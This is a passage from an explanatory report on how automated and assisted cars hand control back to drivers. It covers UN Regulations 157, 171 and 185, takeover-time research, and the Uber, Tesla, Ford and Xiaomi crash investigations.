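|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s at the latest | Intensifies the warning | 144 m | 67 m |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins the minimum risk manoeuvre | 361 m | 167 m |
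| 14 s | Comes to a standstill from 60 km/h | – | 201 m |
| 19 s | Comes to a standstill from 130 km/h | 524 m | – |

### How far ahead the car must ask

For a planned event, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over. This sets a minimum distance. If *v* is the speed, *t* the wait before braking and *a* the deceleration, then

distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *a*)

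At 130 km/h, or 36.1 metres a second, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², so it must issue the demand about 524 metres before the exit. At 60 km/h these distances are 167 and 35 metres, about 201 in total.

In practice a fast car needs more than 524 metres. It normally has to wait three seconds after starting the manoeuvre before it begins to change lanes. If it braked at 4 m/s² for those three seconds, it would use 90 of the 163 metres it needs to stop and slow to 87 km/h. A car that has to cross a lane of traffic to reach the hard shoulder must brake more gently at first, so a careful manufacturer would make it issue the demand sooner.

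The car has to locate the exit using a map or the planned route. It cannot rely on its sensors, because for a top speed of 130 km/h the regulation requires a forward sensor range of only 150 metres.

The driver cannot be the safeguard against an obstacle, because at 130 km/h the car covers the same 150 metres in just over four seconds. By then the stronger warning is about due, and the minimum risk manoeuvre may not begin for almost another six seconds. The regulation therefore requires the car itself to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane. It bases the 150 metres on braking at 5 m/s², which takes 130 metres from that speed and leaves about half a second to react. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary, without waiting ten seconds for the driver.

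This follows Bainbridge's advice that the response must be automatic when a failure does its damage within seconds. The regulation allows for collisions that the car cannot avoid. It requires the car to avoid pedestrians crossing the carriageway only at speeds up to 60 km/h and under specified conditions. But the system must not switch itself off because a situation exceeds its abilities, so a manufacturer cannot design it to return control to the driver just before a collision.

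### Taking over by accident

A driver who reaches for a bag and knocks the steering wheel could end up in charge of the car without noticing. Designers have to prevent this form of mode confusion while still letting the driver take over easily.

The off switch must be hard to press by accident, for example by requiring a double press, and the car has to ensure that the driver is steering when the system goes off. A push on the steering wheel overrides the system only if it exceeds a set force and lasts long enough. The manufacturer has to vary that threshold based on factors that include whether the driver is attentive. If the driver presses the brake or the accelerator without holding the wheel, the system stays on and issues a transition demand. It does the same if the driver uses the indicator.

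During a transition demand, the driver can take over more simply, by taking hold of the wheel, provided the car confirms that the driver is attentive. It can check whether the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead or into the mirrors, or has their head turned towards the driving task. If the car detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or ignore that input.

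When the system switches off, the car must not fall back to a lesser mode that keeps steering or holds the speed, because the driver could mistake that mode for the full system. Emergency braking and stability control remain active, and the car may fade out its steering help while the driver gets used to the wheel.

A driver who is holding the wheel and brakes harder than the car bypasses the attention check. The system switches off whether or not the driver has looked at the road.

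### What an approval shows

The manufacturer applies to a national approval authority. An independent testing body, which the United Nations calls a technical service, audits the manufacturer's safety approach and tests the car on a track and on public roads. If the car passes, the authority grants an approval that other countries applying the regulation recognise.

For the handover, much of this work is examining the manufacturer's evidence. The manufacturer has to list the situations that lead to a transition demand, justify the signs it uses to judge that a driver is available, and explain the force needed to override the steering. Testers can measure other claims directly. For example, they must check that the sensors detect a road user at least as far away as the manufacturer has declared.

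A stopwatch is enough to verify that a car waits ten seconds before it begins to stop, but validation means showing that ten seconds is long enough for drivers. The regulation's main provisions require "sufficient time" for a safe transition, but they don't specify what share of drivers must manage it or how well they must drive afterwards. The FDA's test with 15 nurses could not establish a low error rate for an infusion pump, but the manufacturer did have to watch them use it.

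Evidence from real use could help fill the gap, because every approved car must carry a recorder that logs each transition demand and its cause, how the driver switched the system off, and every minimum risk manoeuvre. Investigators could use these entries to work out how long drivers take to respond and how often they don't respond at all. The clock only has to be accurate to within a second, which is enough to distinguish a takeover of 4 seconds from one of 20, but not 2 seconds from 3. The required entries also show little about how well the driver handled the car after taking over, unless a collision followed.

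### How long drivers take

Ten seconds looks generous compared with the averages that researchers usually report. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on takeovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* and point out that this average covers a wide range of results. The means in Zhang's data ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

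Reported takeover times vary partly because researchers define a takeover differently. Some measure the time until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer the time until the first deliberate input, commonly defined as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. Drivers take about as long to put their hands back on the wheel in most situations, probably because the movement is largely a reflex, but the time to a deliberate input depends on what they have to understand first.

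A driver taking over has to understand the surrounding traffic. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Yoon and colleagues (2019) found that people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual warning and 1.88 seconds when the warning also vibrated, which supports the regulation's ban on purely visual demands. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took longer when they had been using a handheld device and less time when the situation was urgent.

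Urgency explains much of the difference between these averages and the results of Eriksson and Stanton (2017), who tested 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers were either reading or monitoring the automation when the car prompted them to take over, with no danger ahead. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, so the slowest driver took more than two and a half times the regulation's ten seconds.

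That driver could probably have been quicker in an emergency, and a warning that grew stronger after four seconds might have helped. But most experiments have the opposite bias, because they put a hazard a few seconds ahead and so measure people in a hurry. Approaching a planned exit is much more like the situation Eriksson and Stanton studied.

### Why the mean is the wrong number

A manufacturer who designs for the average driver allows too little time for the drivers who need the most. Takeover times are also skewed, because they can't fall below zero but a few drivers take very long. The standard deviation therefore gives a poor idea of how many drivers are that slow.

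Liang and colleagues quote a result from Li and colleagues (2018) in which older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 seconds to take back control, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If the times followed the symmetrical bell curve, about 1 driver in 1,000 would need more than ten seconds. If they followed a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail of slow times, with the same mean and standard deviation, about 1 in 80 would. If 10,000 cars each issued one demand a day, about 10 drivers a day would still not be in control when the car began to stop under the bell curve, and about 120 under the lognormal curve.

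Those two figures don't show which curve is right, so a safety case needs data on how long the slowest 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 drivers take to resume control. An experiment with 26 people can show that very slow takeovers happen, but it is far too small to estimate how often.

### Quick takeovers and good ones

How quickly drivers take over is also a poor measure of success. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers at 120 km/h either 5 or 7 seconds to take over before they reached a hazard. Drivers given 5 seconds took over after 2.10 seconds on average, and those given 7 took 2.89. People respond faster when they have less time, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that they also tend to overreact and drive worse. If drivers were required to take over within 2.5 seconds on average, the 5-second design would pass and the better 7-second design would fail. Gold and colleagues found that drivers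 had low situation awareness even with 7 seconds.

Researchers measure the quality of a takeover by how hard drivers brake, how far they stray from their lane or how close they come to a collision. Liang and colleagues counted 38 such measures and found no accepted standard. Two experimenters can therefore watch similar takeovers and disagree about whether the drivers had enough time.

Liang and colleagues, who work at Delft University of Technology, divide the time budget into two parts:

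time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first deliberate input to steady the car and deal with whatever prompted the demand. Li and colleagues (2021) tested buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and found that drivers needed at least 4 seconds to keep collisions below a preset rate. Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds from ten experiments. They suggest the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

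The 6-second figure is somewhat doubtful because it depends on which time budgets the experimenters chose to test. Liang and colleagues calculated it from the budgets that the experimenters recommended, and in eight of the eleven experiments they list, the recommended budget was the longest one tested or longer. Huang and Pitts (2022) compared 4 seconds with 7 and recommended 7, while Wu and colleagues (2024) tested budgets of up to 15 seconds and recommended 15. If Huang and Pitts had also tested 12 seconds, the average might have been higher.

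For planned events, Regulation 157 compares well with these experiments. The recommended time budgets run from 5 to 15 seconds. A car that issues its demand 524 metres before an exit and holds 130 km/h would reach the exit after 14.5 seconds, close to the top of that range. At 60 km/h, a demand issued 201 metres before the exit gives the driver about 12 seconds.

Liang and colleagues, however, argue against any fixed time budget. Drivers may mistake a very early demand for a false alarm, and Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues propose an adaptive budget instead, in which the car would predict how long this driver will need in this traffic, add a buffer, and time its demand accordingly. A driver reading in dense traffic would get more warning than one already watching an empty road.

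The regulation would allow this, because its ten seconds are a minimum, but it is difficult to predict how long a driver will need. Liang and colleagues identified 23 factors that affect takeover time, many of them interrelated. They rate traffic conditions and sensors on the pedals and steering wheel as widely validated predictors, but measures of the driver's mental state as still emerging. Leaving a drowsy driver short of time is worse than making the demand a little early, so a safe car would have to predict how long this driver might take on a bad day, not the most likely time. There is also less evidence that long time budgets do harm than that short ones do, and Yin and Pan (2020) found that elderly people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

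### What a simulator leaves out

Most of this evidence comes from driving simulators because researchers cannot risk crashing real cars. Liang and colleagues cite real-car data on 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, in which the average takeover time was 1.14 seconds, less than half of Zhang's average. The people in those cars were probably professional test drivers who were watching for trouble, whereas Level 3 lets drivers stop watching the road. The data therefore don't show that ordinary drivers react faster in real cars than in simulators.

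People in a simulator know that they cannot get hurt and that the experimenter has planned an event. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had already taken over once in an experiment were faster the next time, so repeated trials understate takeover times. The participants, like those in the infusion pump test, have not gone months without needing to intervene before the trial. A simulator also cannot show how real traffic reacts when a car stops ahead.

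### Does the stop cover the slow drivers?

The car stops by itself if the driver does not respond within ten seconds, so one could argue that slow drivers do not matter. But if Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver had been on a real motorway at 130 km/h, the car would have begun braking ten seconds after the demand and come to a standstill at 19 seconds. It would then have stood there with its hazard lights on for almost 7 seconds before the driver responded.

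If the car had stopped on the hard shoulder, the reply is a good one, because the driver's lateness caused only some delay and perhaps some embarrassment. The car has a large advantage over the infusion pump, which has no equally safe state to fall back on.

The car may also stop in its own lane, and then other drivers have to react instead. A driver who comes up behind at 130 km/h, takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes hard at 7 m/s² needs about 147 metres to stop. That is easy on a clear, straight road, but the driver cannot stop in time if a lorry hides the stationary car and changes lanes only 80 metres before reaching it. The danger is smaller in a slow-moving queue, which helps to explain why the regulation lets a car without automatic lane changes drive itself only up to 60 km/h. The danger is also a reason to count these stops, which would happen daily on a busy motorway network at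 the lognormal rate of 1 in 80.

The reply is weaker after a severe failure, because the car may have to carry out the manoeuvre with damaged brakes or no main power. The United Nations accepts that a system in this state may no longer meet the regulation's requirements.

The planned stop on the hard shoulder protects a driver who does nothing, but not one who responds quickly and badly. A driver who looks up from a film after two seconds, grabs the wheel and brakes hard switches off the system and cancels the stop. Emergency braking and stability control may still prevent a crash. A test that counts only late takeovers would record this driver as one of the best. Testers should instead score what each driver does in the ten seconds or so after taking control, and look as carefully at those who respond fastest as at those who respond slowest.

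### Rules for the next generation

In June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. The rules cover cars with a driver who can take over and cars with no driver, and require both to be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

The rules come in two legal forms with the same technical content, a global technical regulation that countries can write into their own law and UN Regulation 185. Like Regulation 157, Regulation 185 provides for approvals that other countries recognise. Regulation 185 was still a draft in early December 2026. Under the notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the contracting parties object within six months, and it would come into force on the day of adoption.

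The new rules use the term "fallback user" for the person on standby to drive. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, a car that relies on a fallback user must check that this person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new name for the safe state at the end of a minimum risk manoeuvre.

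It is still unsettled how far this state should differ between a car with a fallback user and one without. A proposal from April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), removed an explanation of the differences from the draft because the experts had not fully explored them, and left the matter to the next phase of work. The question matters because a driverless taxi has to find a safe place to stop by itself, while the designer of a Level 3 car may be tempted to accept a worse place because somebody should have taken over.

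The new rules also rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks, according to the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group in a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). A limit such as ten seconds is easy to check, but it is the same for an alert driver and a drowsy one. A safety case can account for the difference, as long as the assessor knows what evidence to require. Official guidance on that evidence will be considered for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 will come into force about two months earlier if nobody blocks it.

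China has written its own standard, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a car with a human backup driver will have to monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, and all automated cars will need safe procedures for switching the system on and off. Manufacturers must also tell buyers what the system cannot do. China's delegate told the UN forum that the standard builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions.

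### The cars leave the market

Carmakers were withdrawing Level 3 cars while regulators were finishing these rules. In early 2026 only BMW and Mercedes-Benz offered Level 3, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. BMW had introduced its system in March 2024 for an extra 6,000 euros. According to BMWBLOG, it worked on motorways at up to 60 km/h, but not in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C. BMW dropped it from the revised 7 Series in 2026, citing limited benefit to customers and weak demand. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reported in November that development continues.

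Mercedes had raised its system's top speed in Germany to 95 km/h, but S&P Global (2026) describes the system as still constrained by conditions and geography. The company left it out of the revised S-Class. Its plans for Level 3 are unclear. Company representatives told WardsAuto that Mercedes is working on a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), but according to a report carried by the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), the company's technology chief plans to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4.

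Neither company blamed the handover. *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026), by the consultancy TechInsights, does so in part, arguing that BMW had "managed rather than solved" the problem. One way of managing it was to keep the operating conditions narrow. A car that drives itself only in slow traffic and good weather can stop in a short distance and meets fewer surprises, but its owner can seldom use the feature. Weak sales are therefore no evidence that drivers took over badly, and they also mean there are fewer driving records that could settle whether drivers did.

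In the S-Class, Mercedes has replaced the system with an advanced Level 2 one. The new system changes lanes, makes turns and responds to traffic lights on city streets as well as motorways. It does far more of the driving than its predecessor, but the driver must watch the road the whole time.

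## Keeping a supervising driver attentive

The driver of the new Mercedes has much the same job as the operator of Uber's test car in Tempe. Drivers cannot rely on a Level 2 car to issue a transition demand, because it cannot warn them of a danger it has not recognized. They have to notice both the danger and the car's failure to respond to it.

### Six seconds in Tempe

Uber was testing its self-driving software in a modified Volvo XC90. The software steered, accelerated and braked along a mapped route, with one operator behind the wheel. Shortly before 10 pm on 18 March 2018, the car was travelling at 71 km/h when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road ahead of it, more than 100 metres from the nearest crossing. The car hit and killed her. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the investigation report by the US National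 Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | The operator looked down towards a phone. |
| 5.6 | Vehicle, outside the car's path | The car, about 107 m away, kept its speed. |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, stationary | No response |
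| 4.2 | Vehicle, stationary | No response |
| 3.9 | Vehicle, driving along the next lane | No response; the car was 74 m away. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | No response to her; the car began to slow slightly for a planned turn. |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, stationary | No response |
| 2.5 | Bicycle, riding along the next lane | No response |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The software planned to steer around it. |
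| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Steering around it was no longer possible. The software held back the brakes for one second. |
| 1 | Unchanged | The operator looked up. |
| 0.2 | Unchanged | An alert sounded and the software began a gentle slowdown. |
| 0.02 | Unchanged | The operator turned the wheel, at 63 km/h. |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software failed to predict where she would go. It based its predictions on an object's type and previous positions, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an unknown object would stay still. The woman walked steadily across the road for more than four seconds, but each time the software reclassified her, it predicted her path without using her earlier movement. It also did not account for people crossing the road away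 from a crossing, although Uber trained its operators to watch for this.

Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. When a situation required braking harder than 7 m/s², the software waited so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It didn't tell the operator that the wait had begun. If hard braking could still prevent a crash after that second, the car would brake hard. If braking could only make the crash less severe, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently.

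A separate setting let braking increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum of 7 m/s², longer than the 1.2 seconds it had left. Uber later raised this limit to 20, removed the delay and allowed hard braking to soften a collision. With those settings and the same maximum, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would have hit the woman at roughly 38 km/h instead of 63. In Uber's own simulation, its later software recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, early enough to stop the car in time.

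### The operator and the missing safeguards

Uber required the operator to watch the road with hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. A television programme was playing on the operator's account throughout the trip, according to the streaming service's records. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. One glance, on the stretch of road where the car later hit the woman, lasted 26.5 seconds, long enough to travel half a kilometre at the speed limit.

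NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had between two and four seconds to react. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, and full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped it before it reached her. The driver probably had slightly longer than 1.9 seconds to start braking. At the grip police measured on that road, the car needed about 21 of the remaining 74 metres to stop, so at 71 km/h the driver had 2.7 seconds before needing to brake.

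That finding supports blaming the operator, but Uber had also removed much of the protection against the operator's mistake. The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path with its own system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had an interest in the result. But when a British test centre repeated the scene on a track with a dummy, the standard car also stopped in time or slowed greatly.

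Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and removed the second person, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague in the car to notice if they were using a phone.

A camera filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Uber should have realized from this that its requirement was failing. Nobody had reported the operator in Tempe, who had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had earned a performance award a few months earlier. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had put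 a second person back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and installed a camera that chimed when the operator looked away for several seconds.

### Autopilot's inattentive drivers

Uber could choose, train and film its operators, whereas anyone with a driving licence can buy a car that needs the same supervision. Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that adjusts to the traffic, and the driver has to supervise both. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use.

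Many of these turned out to be another driver's fault, unrelated to Autopilot or impossible to judge. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) concentrates on 211 in which the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible:

| How long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard | Crashes |
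|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

So in 59 of the 109 crashes the driver had at least five seconds, more than the operator in Tempe had. In a partly different set of 135 crashes with usable driving data, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for being engaged, which depended mainly on small forces on the steering wheel. A hand resting on the wheel was enough to pass, wherever the driver was looking. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier among makers of Level 2 systems because it combined this weak check with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver isn't in control.

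Another 111 crashes followed what looked like accidental overrides. Of the 55 that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the override. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the steering, and a stronger push switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on. A driver who didn't notice the change could believe the car was still keeping its lane, an error known as mode confusion. Autopilot's design encouraged this error, whereas rival systems let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed steering by themselves.

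The investigation showed that the monitoring accepted drivers who were not watching the road, which is a serious fault for a safety requirement however often it happens. Because the investigation started from crashes, it cannot show how often drivers looked up in time, so it gives no failure rate.

### The recall and what came after

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the cars it had on American roads. In its filing, which NHTSA quoted, the company accepted that its controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update meant to strengthen the checks on the driver and reduce mode confusion. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025), 98.6% of the cars had received the update by July 2025.

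That figure shows only that Tesla delivered the update. In April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened another into whether the update worked. Quartz reports that the agency did so because of crashes involving cars that already had the update and the results of its own preliminary tests. The Washington Times (2024) quotes the regulator's finding of a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. On 6 May, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about the effectiveness of the remedy (*Information Request ID RQ24009*, 2024).

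To answer the question, NHTSA would need to compare how long drivers looked away on similar roads before and after the update. Fewer crashes would be weaker evidence, because drivers might have stopped using the system once its alerts became annoying.

In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman. NHTSA began a special investigation (*NHTSA Opens Investigation Into Fatal Tesla Crash In Texas*, 2026), and the authorities charged the driver with manslaughter (Global News, *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home*, 2026). *Tödlicher Tesla-Unfall in Houston* (Felber, 2026) describes conflicting accounts of Autopilot's role, which Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, disputes. While that role is in dispute, the crash is not evidence for or against the remedy.

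### Stationary obstacles at high speed

Ford's BlueCruise allows hands-off driving on mapped motorways and watches the driver's eyes with a camera, which should monitor attention more strictly than a sensor in the steering wheel. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise still hit stationary vehicles at night, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, and three people died.

Federal regulators reported in January 2025 that Ford had designed the system to hold back its response to distant stationary objects at 62 mph (100 km/h) and above to avoid false alarms. Uber had delayed its brakes for the same reason. Radar constantly picks up bridges, signs and parked cars, and a car that braked for each of them would also be dangerous. But the design leaves the driver to handle a rare and deadly hazard without help at the speeds that allow the least time to react, and few drivers know this.

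A March 2025 crash in China shows how little a late warning helps. A Xiaomi SU7 was driving itself under supervision at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui province when it reached roadworks that closed its lane. According to data that Xiaomi released, the car had prompted the driver to hold the wheel less than eight minutes earlier. It then warned of an obstacle and began to slow. The driver took over about a second later, and the car hit a concrete barrier between two and four seconds after the warning. Its last recorded speed was about 97 km/h, and the crash killed three students.

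These figures come from the company, not an official investigator, but even they show that the warning came too late to rely on. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, which is longer than this driver took, and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 122 metres to stop from 116 km/h. At that speed the car covers 122 metres in 3.8 seconds, so the warning allowed enough time only if the longest estimate is right.

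### What Regulation 171 requires

European rules combine checks on the driver's hands and eyes. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, governs the approval of Level 2 systems and came into force in September 2024. Above 10 km/h, it limits how long a car may wait before responding to a driver who has stopped paying attention.

The car must show a request to hold the wheel once the driver's hands have been off it for five seconds. It may wait up to five seconds more if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must add a sound or vibration within ten seconds of the first request.

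The deadlines are shorter when the driver looks away. After five seconds, the car must issue an eyes-on request, which normally combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration. The car must strengthen the request within three seconds. Within another five seconds, it must issue a direct control alert, which tells the driver to start steering without assistance immediately. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must begin to stop no later than ten seconds after the first strengthened request.

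Suppose a driver at 100 km/h looks down at a phone but keeps both hands on the wheel. If the car uses all the time it has, holds its speed and finally brakes at 4 m/s², the sequence runs as follows:

| Time since the driver looked away | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Requests eyes on the road | 139 m |
| 8 s | Strengthens the request | 222 m |
| 13 s | Instructs the driver to take control | 361 m |
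| 18 s | Begins to stop | 500 m |
| 25 s | Comes to a standstill | 597 m |

These limits are maximums, whereas the ten seconds for a Level 3 car are a minimum, because that car is still responsible for driving while it waits. When a supervising driver is inattentive, the car is moving with nobody properly in charge, so every second of waiting adds risk.

The timetable works well for a driver who has fallen ill or become absorbed in a film, but less well for one who keeps glancing at a phone. In the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, the operator looked down 23 times. Only seven glances lasted three seconds or more, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final one lasted about five seconds, so an eyes-on request at the latest permitted moment would have come just as the operator was looking up.

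NHTSA's crashes show the same weakness. In 50 of the 109, the hazard was visible for less than five seconds, so a driver who looked away as it appeared could have hit it before the first request. At 100 km/h, a driver who responds to that request in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² travels about 236 metres between looking away and stopping. To avoid hitting a stationary object within that distance, the car would have to brake by itself.

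The regulation is less specific about repeated glances. A driver who looks back at the road must keep looking for at least 200 milliseconds to count as attentive again. Manufacturers must also have a strategy for drivers who repeatedly look away, such as requiring a longer look at the road or issuing the next request immediately, but the regulation doesn't specify how many glances are too many.

### Safeguards behind the warnings

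Regulation 171 would have ruled out Uber's decision about the Volvo's brakes, because every approved car must have emergency braking and the assistance system must not switch it off or suppress it. The driver must be able to override the steering with a force of no more than 50 newtons, about the force needed to lift a five-kilogram bag, and the system may stay on during small corrections. If the driver ignores the warnings until the car begins to stop, and this happens more than once on a trip, the car must block the system until the next start. Manufacturers may not mislead customers about what the system can do.

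The central requirement, that the system "shall be designed to ensure the driver remains engaged", is harder to test. UNECE explains that it uses "shall be designed to" where an assessor can check the design more easily than the performance. An assessor can time the warnings and audit how the camera classifies a driver's gaze, but neither check measures how many ordinary drivers are still paying attention after an hour on an empty motorway. Verification is straightforward but validation is largely missing, as with the ten seconds in Regulation 157.

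The regulation's original text left two places blank for hands-off driving, marked "reserved". Regulators have since amended it to allow hands-off driving on motorways. Without the hands-on request, the car loses one of its two signals of driver attention and depends on the camera. Whether that matters depends on how well a hand on the wheel indicates attention.

### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

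In a 2018 experiment on a test track in Sweden, Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a car that steered and braked almost perfectly for about half an hour. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers told some drivers plainly what the car could not do. The car then failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag in its lane, and 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it.

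These drivers would have passed every check in Regulation 171. They saw the object but apparently expected the car to deal with it, and realised too late that it wouldn't. In situation-awareness terms, they perceived the obstacle but failed to foresee what the car would do. The regulation's own introduction states that monitoring systems are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". Nothing in the car can measure whether a driver has understood that the lorry ahead is stationary and that the car is not going to brake, even though a camera can measure the direction of the driver's gaze to within a few degrees.

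*The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) extends this research with four experiments on a test track and public roads. A hidden human driver controlled the cars while participants believed the cars were driving themselves. A notable number of participants crashed after supervising highly reliable assistance. When the car instead appeared to drive itself fully and asked them to take over before the same event, nobody crashed.

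The demand gave the drivers time and made it clear that they now had to deal with the obstacle. Level 2 cars can issue such demands when lane markings fade or a sensor fails, but not for an object they have not detected, and those are the cases in which people die. Pipkorn concludes that assisted and automated driving need separate designs, because what is unsafe in one may be safe in the other.

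On a test track, as in a simulator, drivers who expect a planned event may be more alert than usual, while those who believe nobody would let them hit anything dangerous may be slower to intervene. The 28% crash rate therefore doesn't carry over to motorways. It is much safer to generalize the narrower finding that people can watch an obstacle and still drive into it.

### What drivers do on real roads

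Drivers do often intervene successfully, and cars on ordinary roads can record how they do it. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) collects 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, recorded in cars equipped with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners install themselves. In about two-thirds of the clips, openpilot only recorded while the car's factory system drove.

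The researchers excluded takeovers in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In 65.6% of those where the driver braked or steered, the driver began before the system switched off, though typically by less than a tenth of a second. Most of these drivers were therefore acting on their own judgement of the road rather than reacting to the switch-off.

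Danger often kept growing after drivers took over. Wang and Zhou measured it by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 78.5% of the 2,031 cases where the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead at takeover, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after takeover than in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

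This does not mean that the drivers were braking badly. Take a car 30 metres behind a lorry and closing at 10 metres a second, so that the time to collision is 3 seconds. If the driver immediately slows by 2 m/s² relative to the lorry, the car stops gaining after 5 seconds with 5 metres to spare. On the way, the time to collision still falls to about 2.2 seconds before it recovers. It would improve from the start only if the driver braked harder than

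*closing speed*² ÷ *gap* = 10² ÷ 30 ≈ 3.3 m/s²

Even when a driver starts to take over in good time, the danger can therefore be greater during the takeover than at any point before it. This is a reason to keep emergency braking ready after the driver has taken control, and to judge a takeover by what happens in the seconds after it.

The researchers also reviewed 749 safety-critical cases by hand. In 323 of them, the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead, and in 97 of those, the vehicle was clearly visible on the video but missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded data. The recordings can't show which component was at fault, but they show drivers catching the kind of omission that would not have triggered a warning.

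However, every clip in this collection contains a takeover, so it excludes cases where the driver never noticed the danger. The recordings also do not show the driver's eyes. People who install their own driver-assistance software probably know more about its limits than the average buyer. The study describes how a successful intervention unfolds, but does not measure what share of dangers drivers catch.

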